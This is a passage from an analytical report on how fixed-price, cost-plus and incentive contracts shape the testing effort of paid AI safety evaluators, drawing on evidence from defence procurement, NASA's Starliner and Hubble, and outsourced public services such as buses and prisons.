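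| R as a fraction of L | Fixed price (b = 1) | b = 50% | b = 25% | b = 10% | Cost-plus (b = 0) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One tenth | 3 | 303 | 603 | 1,000 | No limit |
| One quarter | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,397 | No limit |
| One half | 700 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,697 | No limit |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,997 | No limit |

Halving the cost share adds 300 hours of testing, as does doubling R. When R is a tenth of L, an evaluator on a fixed price does almost no testing. Finding a fault would be worth $436,000 to it, about twice the price of the whole contract, but even the first hour of testing has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing one.

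### How far to trust the model

The rule b = R / L does not depend on the 300-hour figure or on the exact shape of f(h), as long as later hours are less productive than earlier ones. It also holds if the evaluator reconsiders after every hour in which it finds nothing, instead of planning its hours in advance. Such an evaluator would become more confident over time that the model was sound, and under the fixed price it would stop at about 370 hours instead of 400.

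If the evaluator charges less because it expects to benefit from finds, the buyer also gains from R through the lower fee, and the best share becomes R / (L + R). In the example, this is 20% instead of 25%, and the buyer would want about 1,100 hours.

Invoices don't show R, and an evaluator has a reason to misstate it. If the evaluator convinced the buyer that it cared about finding faults as much as the buyer did, the rule would give it a fixed price. It could then stop at 400 hours and keep the savings.

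A buyer that is unsure of R should lean towards a small share, because too little testing costs more than too much. The buyer's net gain is the expected value of the finds minus the cost of the hours. Stopping 300 hours early reduces it by about $27,000, and running 300 hours over reduces it by $17,000. For 600 hours, the losses are $140,000 and $55,000. The buyer can also combine a small share with a ceiling on hours. At a 10% share and a ceiling of 1,000 hours, every evaluator in the table does exactly 1,000 hours. But the buyer still has to know that 1,000 is the right number, which depends on how hard the faults are to find.

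The model also assumes honest cost reports. A smaller share reduces what an evaluator gains by skipping an hour, but an evaluator that bills for the skipped hour anyway gains the full $200 whatever the share. How well a small share works therefore depends on the buyer's ability to catch false timesheets. Some padding may still be worth tolerating. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) shows that the best contract for a regulated firm allows some padding, because eliminating it would mean leaving larger profits to low-cost firms.

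The analysis also omits risk aversion, which strengthens the case for a small share. The evaluator always pays for its hours, but in the example it finds a fault in only 18% of full searches. A risk-averse evaluator will value that uncertain gain at less than its average and stop sooner. A small evaluator may also be unable to absorb the loss when an honest job runs to 1,200 hours.

However, the model treats the cost of an hour as fixed at $200. By McAfee and McMillan's argument, an evaluator that bears little of its cost has little reason to automate dull work or avoid expensive staff. Where the evaluator could cut much of its cost in these ways, the best share is higher than R / L.

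### What a find is worth to the evaluator

Reputation can raise R. If a missed fault comes to light after release and clients blame the evaluator, it may lose future work, so finding the fault is worth at least as much as that work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (2014) states that strong enough market penalties should, in theory, secure good quality from any kind of organisation.

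In the worked example, those penalties would have to be very large. An evaluator that does the full job earns $20,000. If future profits were its only reason to find faults, it would do 1,000 hours at a 25% share only if each missed fault cost it the profit on about 55 jobs. Under a fixed price, R would have to equal L, which is the profit on about 218 jobs. If only half of all missed faults were discovered, both numbers would double. Reputation can also bring in more than the profit on existing work, because a well-publicised find may attract new clients, staff and donations, but only if the developer lets the evaluator publish it.

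Reputation is also a weaker incentive when the loss of business is far off. The impatient manager in Laffont and Tirole's quality model discounts sales that will disappear in a few years, and an evaluator with funding for only one year might do the same. Hart and colleagues note that a government can replace a contractor that does a bad job, but it first has to notice that the job was bad.

Nonprofit status weakens the incentive to cut quality by making the savings less valuable to the founder. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, model a founder who chooses quality after being paid, when customers cannot prove in court that it is poor. Cutting quality saves money but hurts the founder's reputation or conscience. In a for-profit company, the founder keeps the savings as income. A nonprofit cannot pay out profits, so its founder can enjoy them only as perks, such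 as better offices or longer holidays, and values each dollar of perks at some fraction d of a dollar in cash. The founder therefore gains less by cutting quality, and customers who understand this will pay more.

This replaces b × c with d × b × c in the evaluator's stopping rule. If d is one half, the evaluator in the example does 700 hours of testing under a fixed price instead of 400. If d is one quarter, it does the full 1,000, and the buyer gets the right amount of testing without sharing any costs.

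However, d may be close to 1 for a nonprofit evaluator. Glaeser and Shleifer count shorter working days and lower effort among the perks, and an evaluator that skips hours gets these directly. A research group short of money may also want to spend what it saves on its own projects, and value those dollars as highly as an owner values a dividend. Such a group might care deeply about AI safety and still cut a paid evaluation short to return to work it considered more important. Donations help because an extra dollar saved matters less to an organisation that already has enough money.

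A buyer can also learn something about R from nonprofit status. Under certain conditions in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, founders who care more about quality are more likely to choose it. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies diamonds, is a nonprofit, and suggest that this is partly to assure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it.

Repeat business raises R if the buyer wants to know about faults. A government institute that commissions tests to learn what a model can do can rerun a reported attack, confirm that it works, and hire the evaluator again. Even then, repeat business can encourage waste if the buyer uses what it learns about costs to set the next price. When a buyer sees a low cost and cuts the next price, sellers learn to hide their savings, which economists call the ratchet effect. An evaluator that openly finished a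 job in 400 hours might expect a 400-hour budget next time, so it has a reason to use up all the hours in its current budget, whether or not they are useful.

Repeat business lowers R if the buyer would prefer a clean report. A developer about to release a model may face a delay, extra work on safeguards and bad publicity if the evaluator finds something serious. If the evaluator expects such a finding to cost it $500,000 in future profit, equal to the profit on 25 jobs, R falls from $1.09 million to $590,000. Under a fixed price, the evaluator then stops after about 135 hours instead of 400. With a 25% share, it stops after about 735 hours instead of 1,000. A smaller share could offset this reduction.

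But if the expected loss is larger than the evaluator's total gain from a find, R is negative, and no cost share will make the evaluator want to search. A cost-plus contract or an hourly rate would still get the buyer 1,000 hours of work, but the evaluator would do best to spend them on tests it expected the model to pass.

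## What happened when defence and space buyers changed contract form?

The US Department of Defense has switched between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts for about a century, so its record should show the effects of switching. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on cost. They have much less evidence about schedule and almost no evidence about quality, which matters most to the buyer of a safety evaluation. The clearest evidence about cuts to testing comes from two failures at NASA, one under each form of contract.

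### A century of changing preferences

Sanders, Lobkovsky Meitiv and colleagues trace the US government's shifts away from and back to cost-plus contracts in *Avoiding Terminations, Single-Offer Competition, and Costly Changes with Fixed-Price Contracts*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. After the First World War, fears of profiteering led the government to prohibit most cost-plus contracts. Rearmament brought them back, and they remained the main form after 1945. In the 1950s the average military aircraft programme overran its baseline cost by 220%.

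Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, moved much of the department's spending from cost-plus-fixed-fee to incentive and fixed-price contracts. He claimed that each dollar moved saved at least ten cents. The economist F. M. Scherer was sceptical in *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1964), because a contractor that will bear more of any overrun bargains harder for a high target cost, and may then come in under the target without having saved anything. He also thought contractors cared more about future orders and keeping their engineers busy than about the profit on one job, which would weaken any incentive in the contract. In 1968 Irving Fisher of the RAND Corporation reappraised the Air Force's experience and also suspected that higher targets explained much of the apparent saving.

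In the worked example, suppose the evaluator persuades the developer that the job will cost $240,000, then spends the usual $200,000. The $40,000 difference counts as a saving. At a 25% cost share, the evaluator earns an extra $10,000, though it has worked exactly as it would have under the lower target.

Fixed prices also spread to the development of new weapons in the 1960s, and costs kept growing. The department went back to cost-plus for development in the 1970s, then returned to fixed prices in the 1980s. This time, policy pushed buyers to use fixed prices even for difficult projects that they would otherwise have put on cost-plus. According to Sanders and colleagues, a 1989 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that development programmes under fixed prices had higher cost growth than the others.

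The best-known failure of the period was the A-12, a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed in 1988 to develop it under a fixed-price incentive contract. The aircraft grew too heavy, costs passed the contract's ceiling, and the Pentagon cancelled it in January 1991 before receiving any planes. The government demanded almost $1.3 billion back, and the companies sued for wrongful termination. The case ended 23 years later, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, each agreed to provide $200 million in products and services.

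Frank Kendall, who later ran the Pentagon's purchasing, often cited the A-12 as a warning. He thought the contract left the government no room to adjust, and said "we threw away a fair amount of money, we didn't get anything". Still, under a cost-plus contract the government might only have paid for a longer failure. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles and sensors bought on a cost-plus basis, also proved too difficult to build, even with a growing budget.

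Kendall set out five conditions for using fixed-price contracts for development: firm requirements, qualified suppliers, low technical risk, a seller able to absorb an overrun, and a business reason for the seller to continue if costs overrun. A rerun of a standard benchmark probably meets all five, but open-ended red-teaming by a small nonprofit may meet only the condition of qualified suppliers.

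### The French switch to fixed prices

France's switch to fixed-price contracts looks like a success. Its defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), abandoned cost-plus contracts in the late 1980s because of large overruns, and now buys nearly all its weapons at fixed prices. *Cost Efficiency of Defense Procurement* (Euske and Wang, 2012) cites research that puts French overruns at 5–10%, against an average of 26% in the United States.

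Contract form is only one of the differences between the two countries. The French state controlled nearly four-fifths of the country's defence industry, and government representatives often sat on company boards. The DGA had about 54,000 staff, including engineers from France's elite schools, who could estimate what a weapon should cost and follow the work closely. Under a "responsibility principle", whichever side caused an overrun paid for it. Parliament voted on spending for several years at a time, so the DGA could promise long production runs. Euske and Wang conclude that fixed prices worked because the French government knew nearly as much about costs as its suppliers did.

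Overruns also measure cost only against the original price, so they are a poor guide to whether that price was reasonable. *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice* (Wang and San Miguel, 2011) argues that a seller facing an uncertain job will ask for a higher fixed price to cover the risk, and will add more if the buyer can't check its estimate. For example, an evaluator might quote a fixed price of $260,000 and stick to it. Under cost-plus, the same evaluator might estimate $220,000 and finish at $242,000. Only the cost-plus job overruns, by 10%, but the fixed-price job costs the buyer $18,000 more.

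Wang and San Miguel present no new measurements. They do offer a remedy for sole-source purchases, in which the seller states its expected cost and thereby chooses its own terms:

profit = N / T + (N / T²) × (T − actual cost)

T is the cost the seller announces, and N is a constant the buyer sets. A lower T raises the seller's target profit but also its cost share, N / T², so a seller that deliberately announces too low a cost pays heavily for the overrun. If it announces too high a cost, its target profit falls. Its expected profit is highest when T equals the cost it expects.

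If a developer used this formula and set N so that an announced cost of $200,000 gave the usual $20,000 profit, the cost share for that announcement would be 10%. An evaluator that secretly planned to stop after 400 hours and spend $80,000 would make $32,000 by announcing $200,000, but $50,000 by announcing $80,000. The formula would therefore lead the evaluator to announce its true costs, but would pay it more for doing less. The low announcement would at least warn the developer, although an evaluator with much better tools might announce the same figure.

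### Why raw comparisons mislead

Buyers tend to give fixed prices to work that is easy to describe and estimate. If fixed-price contracts turn out better, the reason may be that buyers chose easier jobs for them.

Suppose a buyer has 100 easy jobs that overrun by 5% and 100 hard jobs that overrun by 30%, and that contract form has no effect on either figure. The buyer uses fixed-price contracts for most of the easy jobs and cost-plus contracts for most of the hard ones.

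| | Fixed price | Cost-plus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy jobs | 90 | 10 |
| Hard jobs | 20 | 80 |
| Average overrun | 9.5% | 27.2% |

Anyone comparing the averages would conclude that fixed prices cut overruns by about two-thirds, when in fact they did nothing.

Real buyers sort their purchases like this. Brown and colleagues studied defence contracts for 29 kinds of product, from landscaping to guided missiles, and found that fixed prices were also more likely when many firms could supply the product. Keith Crocker and Kenneth Reynolds found the same kind of sorting in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (1993), a study of how the Air Force bought fighter engines from Pratt & Whitney and General Electric. The Air Force used looser pricing terms when the technology was uncertain and tighter ones when the supplier had a record of disputes. The study explains why buyers choose a contract form,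 but not how that form affects the engines.

One way to deal with selection is to compare contracts for similar work. The Pentagon's 2013 annual report on its own purchasing, as Sanders and colleagues describe it, analysed 433 major programmes from 1970 to 2011. It controlled for the content of the work, whether the product was an aircraft (which added 22 percentage points to cost growth) and whether work had begun before the two sides settled the terms. With those controls, contract type made no statistically significant difference to cost growth. The Institute for Defense Analyses had reached the same result in 2009. Both studies could have missed a small effect, because weapons costs vary so much for other reasons.

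Kendall had said much the same about low-rate production, the small early batches of a new weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fix Isn't In*, Kendall reports seeing no significant difference in results between cost-plus and fixed-price contracts. The suggested reason is that contractors at this stage are trying to win the much larger order for full production and know they may lose the programme if they perform poorly. In the stopping model, R is so large that the cost share hardly matters. An AI evaluator has a comparable incentive only if future clients can find out how well it searched.

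The two forms also differ less in practice than in a contract manual. The Pentagon's 2014 report points out that a fixed price holds only while the work stays the same, and that buyers often modify the contract when a technical problem comes up. Its example is an Air Force logistics system, later cancelled, whose fixed-price contracts were at times almost indistinguishable from cost-plus. US law can also narrow the gap, because defence contractors must often disclose accurate cost estimates when they negotiate a price. Euske and Wang quote the economist William Rogerson's argument that this keeps the price close to the contractor's actual cost, so that a fixed-price contract starts to work like cost reimbursement.

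### What six million contracts show

Sanders and colleagues used the federal procurement database to examine nearly 6 million defence contracts completed between fiscal years 2007 and 2013. They grouped cost-reimbursement, time-and-materials and labour-hour contracts as "cost-based". On expert advice, they excluded fixed-price level-of-effort contracts from the fixed-price group because these work too much like cost-based ones.

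The database has no direct measure of performance, so the researchers used four substitutes: the number of bids, the number of change orders, how far those changes raised the contract's cost ceiling, and whether the government terminated any of the contract. They compared contracts of similar size and checked whether the results held for aircraft, long contracts and contracts with competition.

Neither contract form did consistently better on cost. Fixed-price contracts had more change orders, but the difference was minimal below $1 million. Ceilings rose more on cost-based contracts in every size class except the largest, $75 million and above. Among contracts planned to last at least two years and worth between $1 million and $75 million, cost-based ones did better. Competition seemed to help both forms about equally.

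Terminations showed a much clearer pattern. The government terminated fixed-price contracts at about twice the rate of cost-based ones in every size class and under most of the controls. For contracts below $10 million, the fixed-price rate was often three and a half times the cost-based rate. Large fixed-price research and development contracts, with ceilings of $75 million or more, regularly had termination rates of at least 10%. Almost all the terminated software contracts of that size were fixed-price, although the samples were small.

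Fixed-price contracts ended early more often, even though selection should make them look safer if buyers give fixed prices to the easier work. Sanders and colleagues' conclusion that termination is an intrinsic risk of fixed prices seems too strong. They themselves suggest that the two forms may differ in how much it costs to close a contract, and a buyer that cancels an order for ordinary goods can often reorder them elsewhere. They also specified some of the links in their statistical model in advance, and the learning algorithm found no further outcomes that depended on contract form. They took this as a possible reason for humility about how much contract form matters.

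Terminations may also hide overruns, because costs stop growing when a contract ends early. Unlike an aircraft maker, which cannot deliver an aircraft if it runs out of money, an evaluator that runs out after 400 hours can still deliver a report. A database like this one would count that contract as a success.

### Starliner and the test that Boeing did not run

NASA's Commercial Crew programme comes closer to a natural experiment, because two companies did the same job for the same buyer under the same form of contract. In September 2014 NASA agreed fixed prices of up to $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. Each company had to develop a spacecraft, prove it in test flights, and then carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA hoped to have both spacecraft in service by 2017.

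SpaceX's Crew Dragon flew to the International Space Station without a crew in March 2019. In April the same capsule exploded during a ground test of its escape engines, which exposed a dangerous fault while nobody was aboard. SpaceX corrected the fault, carried two astronauts to the station in May 2020 and began regular service that November.

Boeing's Starliner made its first flight, also without a crew, in December 2019. The capsule read the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, which set its clock 11 hours wrong. It then acted as though it were at a different point in the mission, burned too much fuel and could not reach the station. While it was in orbit, engineers checking the rest of the software found another error, which might have made the discarded service module hit the crew capsule on the way home. They fixed it a few hours before landing.

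Boeing had tested the software in segments and had not run the whole mission from launch to docking. Its test of the launch phase stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket. If the test had run a little longer, it would have shown the capsule missing the engine burn that should have put it in the right orbit. John Mulholland, then Boeing's programme manager, said in February 2020 that a full run would have taken more than 25 hours and that the team had thought shorter tests more sensible. He denied that the team had taken shortcuts or that cost had been a factor.

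A joint NASA and Boeing review produced 80 recommendations, including an end-to-end test before every flight using as much real flight hardware as possible. NASA's Steve Stich acknowledged that the agency had watched SpaceX more closely because SpaceX's methods were less familiar, and that perhaps too few NASA people had followed Boeing's software.

Boeing probably skipped the 25-hour simulation because it misjudged what its shorter tests could miss. The saving was trivial in a contract of this size, and Boeing set aside $410 million to cover a repeat of the flight. A company that understood the odds would have run the test under any form of contract. Skipping it also looks like what theory predicts, because under a fixed price Boeing kept whatever it saved by testing less. That incentive may have encouraged the misjudgement, but nobody has shown that it did.

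SpaceX's success shows that a fixed price does not by itself prevent thorough testing. But the comparison covers only two companies, which also differed in other ways, so it can't establish that the fixed price was harmless. SpaceX, for instance, had been flying cargo to the station in an earlier Dragon capsule since 2012.

The effects on cost and schedule are easier to see. Both spacecraft were years late. Starliner repeated its uncrewed flight successfully in May 2022 and carried a crew in June 2024, but thruster failures and helium leaks led NASA to bring it home empty. Boeing's losses on the programme passed $2 billion, most of which would have fallen on NASA under cost-plus. However, NASA's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million on top of the fixed price, mainly to avoid a gap in flights to the station.

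Boeing also learned of its mistake publicly, within an hour of launch. If an evaluator skips a comparable test, the evaluator and its client may never learn what was missed. The prospect of such a visible and expensive failure did not make Boeing run the test, so a developer should not assume that concern for reputation will make an evaluator run one.

Testing can also fall short when the buyer reimburses costs. Perkin-Elmer made the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope under a cost-reimbursement contract with NASA, and polished it to the wrong shape because of a misassembled measuring device. The board of inquiry led by Lew Allen found in 1990 that two other instruments had shown the error before launch, but staff discounted both because they believed the faulty device was more accurate. An independent test of the finished optics would have shown which was right, but nobody ran one,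 partly because it was expensive.

Unlike a fixed-price contract, Perkin-Elmer's did not reward it for skipping that test. But the project was over budget and behind schedule, and its staff trusted their main instrument. An AI evaluator on a cost-plus contract could likewise fail to check an odd result deep in a transcript, especially in the last week before a model's release.

### Bonuses for disappointing work

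If neither a fixed price nor reimbursement secures quality, a buyer might try paying for quality directly with an award fee. The Defense Department did this on a large scale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the results using a probability sample of 93 contracts with award or incentive fees. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* estimates that the department paid $8 billion in award fees on the contracts under study, regardless of whether the results fell short of, met or exceeded expectations.

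GAO identified several reasons. Officials often judged contractors on criteria only loosely connected to cost, schedule or the performance of the weapon. They paid much of the available fee for work that their own plans described as "acceptable" or "average". They also gave contractors another chance to earn fees they had missed, a practice known as rollover. The department had collected no data to test its belief that fees improved performance.

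The study shows how a bonus based on judgment can turn into ordinary pay. Officials have to work with the contractor for years, and a low score is unpleasant to give and can lead to an argument. The study leaves open whether award fees can work, because the department rarely made them depend on good results.

Later reforms dealt with the most obvious abuses. Under new federal guidance, agencies were to link fees to results and pay nothing for work that did not meet a contract's basic requirements. A 2009 change to the purchasing rules banned rollover. GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* reports that Congress cut one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, by almost $65 million because the programme office had carried unpaid fees forward.

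These reforms help most where the buyer eventually sees the result. The Air Force can find out whether an aircraft flies as far as promised. A developer that receives a null result would have to base the fee on punctuality, clear writing and how careful the testers seemed, the kind of criteria GAO criticised. It could do better by tying the fee to what it finds when it repeats part of the work or plants a fault for the evaluator to catch.

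### The current US preference for fixed prices

The federal government is moving towards fixed prices again. In October 2025, the council responsible for the purchasing rules issued new text for Part 16, which governs contract types, and for seven other parts (Edwards, 2025, *FAR Council Issues Changes to 8 Parts of Acquisition Regulation*). President Trump went further on 30 April 2026 with Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), which makes fixed-price contracts with performance-based considerations the default.

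The order's stated reasons are unpredictable costs, bloated overhead and weak incentives to perform. It cites about $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024, and presents private companies, which often pay a fixed sum for a well-defined outcome, as the model. According to the order, cost reimbursement also allows poorly defined deliverables. But the evidence on how buyers choose contracts suggests that they often use cost reimbursement because they cannot define the deliverable, a problem that a fixed price does not solve.

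The order treats cost reimbursement as appropriate in some circumstances, such as research and the development of major systems before production. For other work, officials must justify any departure from fixed prices in writing, and the head of the agency must approve large ones. The order also required agencies to try to renegotiate their ten largest non-fixed-price contracts within 90 days, again with an exception for research and development.

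Rhodes and colleagues issued guidance for applying the order in June 2026. Agency heads must approve a written justification for contracts worth at least $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. The guidance exempts research and development. The requirement covers fixed-price level-of-effort contracts as well as cost-plus and hourly ones, so a buyer cannot avoid it by agreeing a fixed sum for a fixed number of hours.

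Few AI evaluations are likely to reach these thresholds. The invented evaluation costs $220,000, and the lowest threshold is about 45 times that. Some evaluations might also count as research. But smaller purchases face the same general preference for fixed prices. Under *FAR Overhaul*, an official who chooses another form must normally explain why in the contract file and describe plans to move towards fixed prices. If an agency treats an evaluation as a commercial service, it must generally use a fixed price from the start.

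An agency can still use a level-of-effort contract when it cannot define the work clearly and has reasonable assurance that less effort would not achieve the intended result. An agency buying a search for dangerous abilities could make that case if a shorter search would miss many more faults, as in the worked example. Before the search began, it would have to decide how many hours it wanted.

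## What happens to unspecified quality in public works and services?

In civilian purchasing, many buyers order similar work at the same time under different terms, which rarely happens with weapons, so researchers can more easily separate a contract's effect from the difficulty of the job. But like weapons studies, most civilian studies measure cost and delay, and few measure quality. A contractor that saves money may have become more efficient or may have delivered worse work that nobody recorded.

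### Road builders and the deadline

Minnesota gives its highway contractors a set number of working days and charges them a penalty for each day over, but leaves the pace of work up to them. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) obtained the state engineers' daily records for 466 of these contracts from 1996 to 2005. The records included the hours that crews planned and worked, which let the researchers observe effort that is normally hidden.

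Lewis and Bajari first predicted each job's total hours and daily work rate from what the contractor knew at the start, such as the size of the contract. When a job turned out to need more hours than predicted, the crew also worked longer days than predicted. Contractors apparently waited to see how hard the job was before deciding how hard to work. About 11% of contracts finished exactly on the deadline, and these had larger penalties relative to their length than contracts that finished early or late. Lewis and Bajari estimate that doubling the penalty on an average contract would make it about 20% less likely to run late. They acknowledge that the penalties did not vary as they would in an experiment, so the contractors may have had other reasons to finish on time.

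A deadline gives a contractor no reward for finishing sooner. Lewis and Bajari simulated charging contractors 10% of the cost of traffic delays for every day of work, starting with the first. In the simulation, contractors and drivers together gained about $267,000 per contract compared with having no penalties, while the existing penalties gained them only $26,000. A minimum number of hours in an AI evaluation contract would probably work like a deadline. If the minimum were 1,000 hours, many evaluators would log those hours and stop, and one with a promising lead at that point would have no financial reason to follow it.

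Contractors who hurry might build worse roads. Lewis and Bajari assume they do not, because a state engineer checks materials at random and the state can penalise poor work. Their earlier study of California highways offers some support, since contracts awarded on speed as well as price had no more detected quality violations than contracts awarded on price alone. In both studies, inspectors on site could see and test the road.

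### French buses under two kinds of contract

French cities hire a single operator to run their buses and trams, under either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, studied 59 urban networks from 1985 to 1993, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille. They argue that which contract form a city used was mostly a historical accident. Cities renewed contracts automatically, and only 1.1% of arrangements changed form during the period. Operators' estimated inefficiency also did not differ significantly between the two contract forms.

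After accounting for scale, Gagnepain and Ivaldi found that average costs were about 4% lower under fixed prices. In the raw data they were 30% higher, but that comparison is misleading because it ignores the size of the networks and the large economies of scale in public transport. In a later paper, they allowed for the influence of local politics on the choice of contract and put operators' costs 12.1% lower under fixed prices. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. The 2002 paper also reports that managers under cost-plus make no effort to cut costs, but this follows from the assumptions of its model, not from observation.

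These savings probably came mostly from efficiency. The local authority sets the routes, capacity, fares and quality of service, and it owns the vehicles, so an operator cannot save money by running fewer buses, but it can manage its staff better or train drivers to use less fuel. An operator might also let its buses get dirty or its drivers get rude, which would not appear in the cost data.

A saving of 4% to 12.1% on the invented evaluation's $200,000 cost would be worth $8,000 to $24,200. In the stopping model, the larger saving would offset the harm from stopping just under 300 hours early, but it is far less than the $140,000 the buyer loses when the evaluator stops 600 hours early. A fixed price can therefore be a good deal if it shortens the search only a little.

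### Low bids in Turin

A buyer can also weaken quality through how it chooses a contractor. Until 2003, Turin awarded public works such as roads and bridges through auctions that automatically excluded the largest discounts and picked a winner from nearer the average. The rule protected the city from reckless bids, but it made the auction something like a lottery and encouraged collusion. After a collusion case became public, the city began giving each contract to the lowest credible bidder, and the surrounding county followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other Italian authorities from copying it until 2006.

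In *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, Decarolis (2013) compared Turin with similar authorities before and after the switch. Turin's winning discount grew by about 13% of the reserve price (the most the city was willing to pay). But cost overruns grew by 6% of the reserve price, and delays by 28% of the time allowed in the contract. Decarolis concludes that renegotiation cost the buyer at least half of what it had saved on winning prices.

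In the county, the discount grew by only 8% of the reserve price. Overruns and delays rose by about a third as much as in the city, and neither increase was statistically significant. The county seems to have checked more carefully whether low bids were believable. After the switch, the time between opening the bids and awarding the contract increased by almost twice as much there as in the city. Checking takes engineers' time, and bidders who expect it offer smaller discounts.

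Decarolis had no direct measure of the quality of the finished works, and used cost overruns and delays as proxies. These would be poor proxies for the quality of an AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator wins the job in the worked example by bidding $28,600 (13%) below the usual $220,000. It can recover the money by skipping 143 hours of work and will still finish on time and on budget, but the chance of missing a serious fault rises from 10% to 14%.

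A large Italian utility company kept price competition without this loss of quality. It audited its suppliers' work, scored each supplier on the results, and announced that the scores would count alongside price in future auctions. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) found that compliance rose from 25% to 90% of the audited items. A later version of the paper (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the improvement lasted, extended to every supplier and every item, and cost the utility almost nothing.

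This is some of the best evidence that suppliers can raise quality when future work depends on it. It also shows how poor quality had been when only price counted. But the utility could send someone to check whether a crew had followed the safety rules. To get the same effect, a developer would need some way to test the search behind each report, as it would with an award fee.

### Services that are hard to specify

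US cities seem to avoid outsourcing services whose quality is hard to measure. *Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, 2007) combined survey data on 1,043 cities with ratings from 23 city managers, who rated 30 services on how hard it is to measure quality, how unpredictable the work is, and how hard it is to replace a contractor. A service rated one standard deviation harder to contract for was about 8 percentage points less likely to go to a private firm, a drop of about 40%, since cities contracted out only about 20% of services. Police work was the hardest to contract for, and meter reading and vehicle towing were among the easiest.

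Legal services are an exception, because cities often buy them from private firms even though the managers considered them hard to specify. Levin and Tadelis point out that the standard contract for legal work pays for time instead of performance. A city can't specify a correct legal opinion in advance, just as a developer can't specify an evaluation's result. The comparison suggests that an hourly contract is a normal way to buy expert judgment, though the study has no data on whether the cities got good advice.

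The model in the paper also explains what an hourly contract leaves out. It treats the quality of the work as

quality = (baseline productivity + extra effort) × hours

The buyer can easily enforce the hours, but the extra effort is hidden and tiring, so a worker paid only for time makes none. If bored testers in the worked example worked at half the usual rate, 1,000 hours of their testing would find only as many faults as 500 hours by a motivated team. They would catch 69% of faults instead of 90%. The model leaves out testers who care about the result, who would do better.

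Levin and Tadelis studied what cities chose to outsource, but did not observe how well the services turned out. *Outsourcing Public Services* (Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, 2019) reviews studies of the results, covering only those that deal credibly with the differences between places that outsource and places that do not. It groups services by what the buyer can establish about quality. The last column of the table adds the parts of an AI evaluation that seem closest to each group.

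| What the buyer can establish about quality | Public service | Closest part of an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| It can specify quality and prove a shortfall cheaply | Garbage collection | Rerunning a named test with fixed prompts |
| It has only an imperfect measure | Road maintenance, transport | Attempts made and tokens used |
| Both sides know the quality, but neither could prove it in court | Prisons, fire protection | The skill of a team working in the developer's office |
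| Only the seller knows the quality | Residential care for young people | Whether a tester ignored an odd reply |

Andersson and colleagues found that outsourcing usually lowers costs, and tends to do so without much harm to quality when services are easy to specify. Results for services that are hard to specify, such as prisons and job placement, are mixed but on balance favour public provision. Older reviews reported savings of around 20% with no loss of quality, but many of the underlying studies used weaker comparisons. They also covered the years when governments first opened services to competition, when there was probably more waste to remove.

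A city that hires a garbage company changes who owns the operation, how much managers gain from savings, and often how much competition they face. Because outsourcing involves more than a choice of contract form, the review cannot establish how the same company would behave under a cost-plus contract. But it suggests that a strong incentive to save money is safer when the buyer can specify what it wants.

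### Private prisons

Hart and colleagues used prisons as their main example of a service whose quality a contractor might cut, and evidence on young offenders in Florida fits their prediction fairly well. *The Effectiveness of Juvenile Correctional Facilities* (Bayer and Pozen, 2005) compared for-profit, nonprofit and public facilities, using detailed records of each offender's background and criminal history to help adjust for differences in the young people each facility received. For-profit facilities cost the government less than nonprofit or state-run ones, but the young people they released were more likely to reoffend. Bayer and Pozen calculated that, in the long run, the extra crime cancelled out what the government saved by using for-profit rather than nonprofit facilities.

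Glaeser and Shleifer's model would predict the advantage of nonprofits over for-profit operators. Nonprofits may also have different staff. Andersson and colleagues cite research showing that staff in nonprofit and public organisations are more willing to do unpaid work, apparently because people with that willingness choose those employers. An AI safety nonprofit may likewise attract testers who keep working after the budget runs out, but nobody has measured whether it does.

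Mississippi paid its private prisons for each occupied bed per day, so they earned more when inmates stayed longer. Anita Mukherjee's *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (2021) uses sudden changes in prison capacity to compare similar inmates in private and public prisons. Those in private prisons served about 90 extra days, which offset half of the savings from using private prisons. They also received more conduct violations, which can delay an inmate's release. The extra time had no apparent effect on reoffending.

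This is closer to padding than to cutting quality. The state paid by the day, and the prisons sold it extra days that achieved little. An hourly rate gives an evaluator a similar incentive to add hours. The prisons could also influence the record used to decide how long an inmate stayed, much as an evaluator can influence a developer's view of whether the model needs more testing.

In Brazil, outsourcing did not seem to harm prison quality. Sandro Cabral, Sérgio Lazzarini and Paulo Furquim de Azevedo, in *Private Operation with Public Supervision* (2010), studied prisons where private companies ran daily operations while public officials supervised on site. These prisons cost less than ordinary public ones and did at least as well on measures of security, order and services to inmates. The researchers credit the public supervisors, who could see when a company was saving money at the inmates'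 expense. The study covered few prisons, so other differences between them may explain some of the result.

### Telling efficiency from a cut in quality

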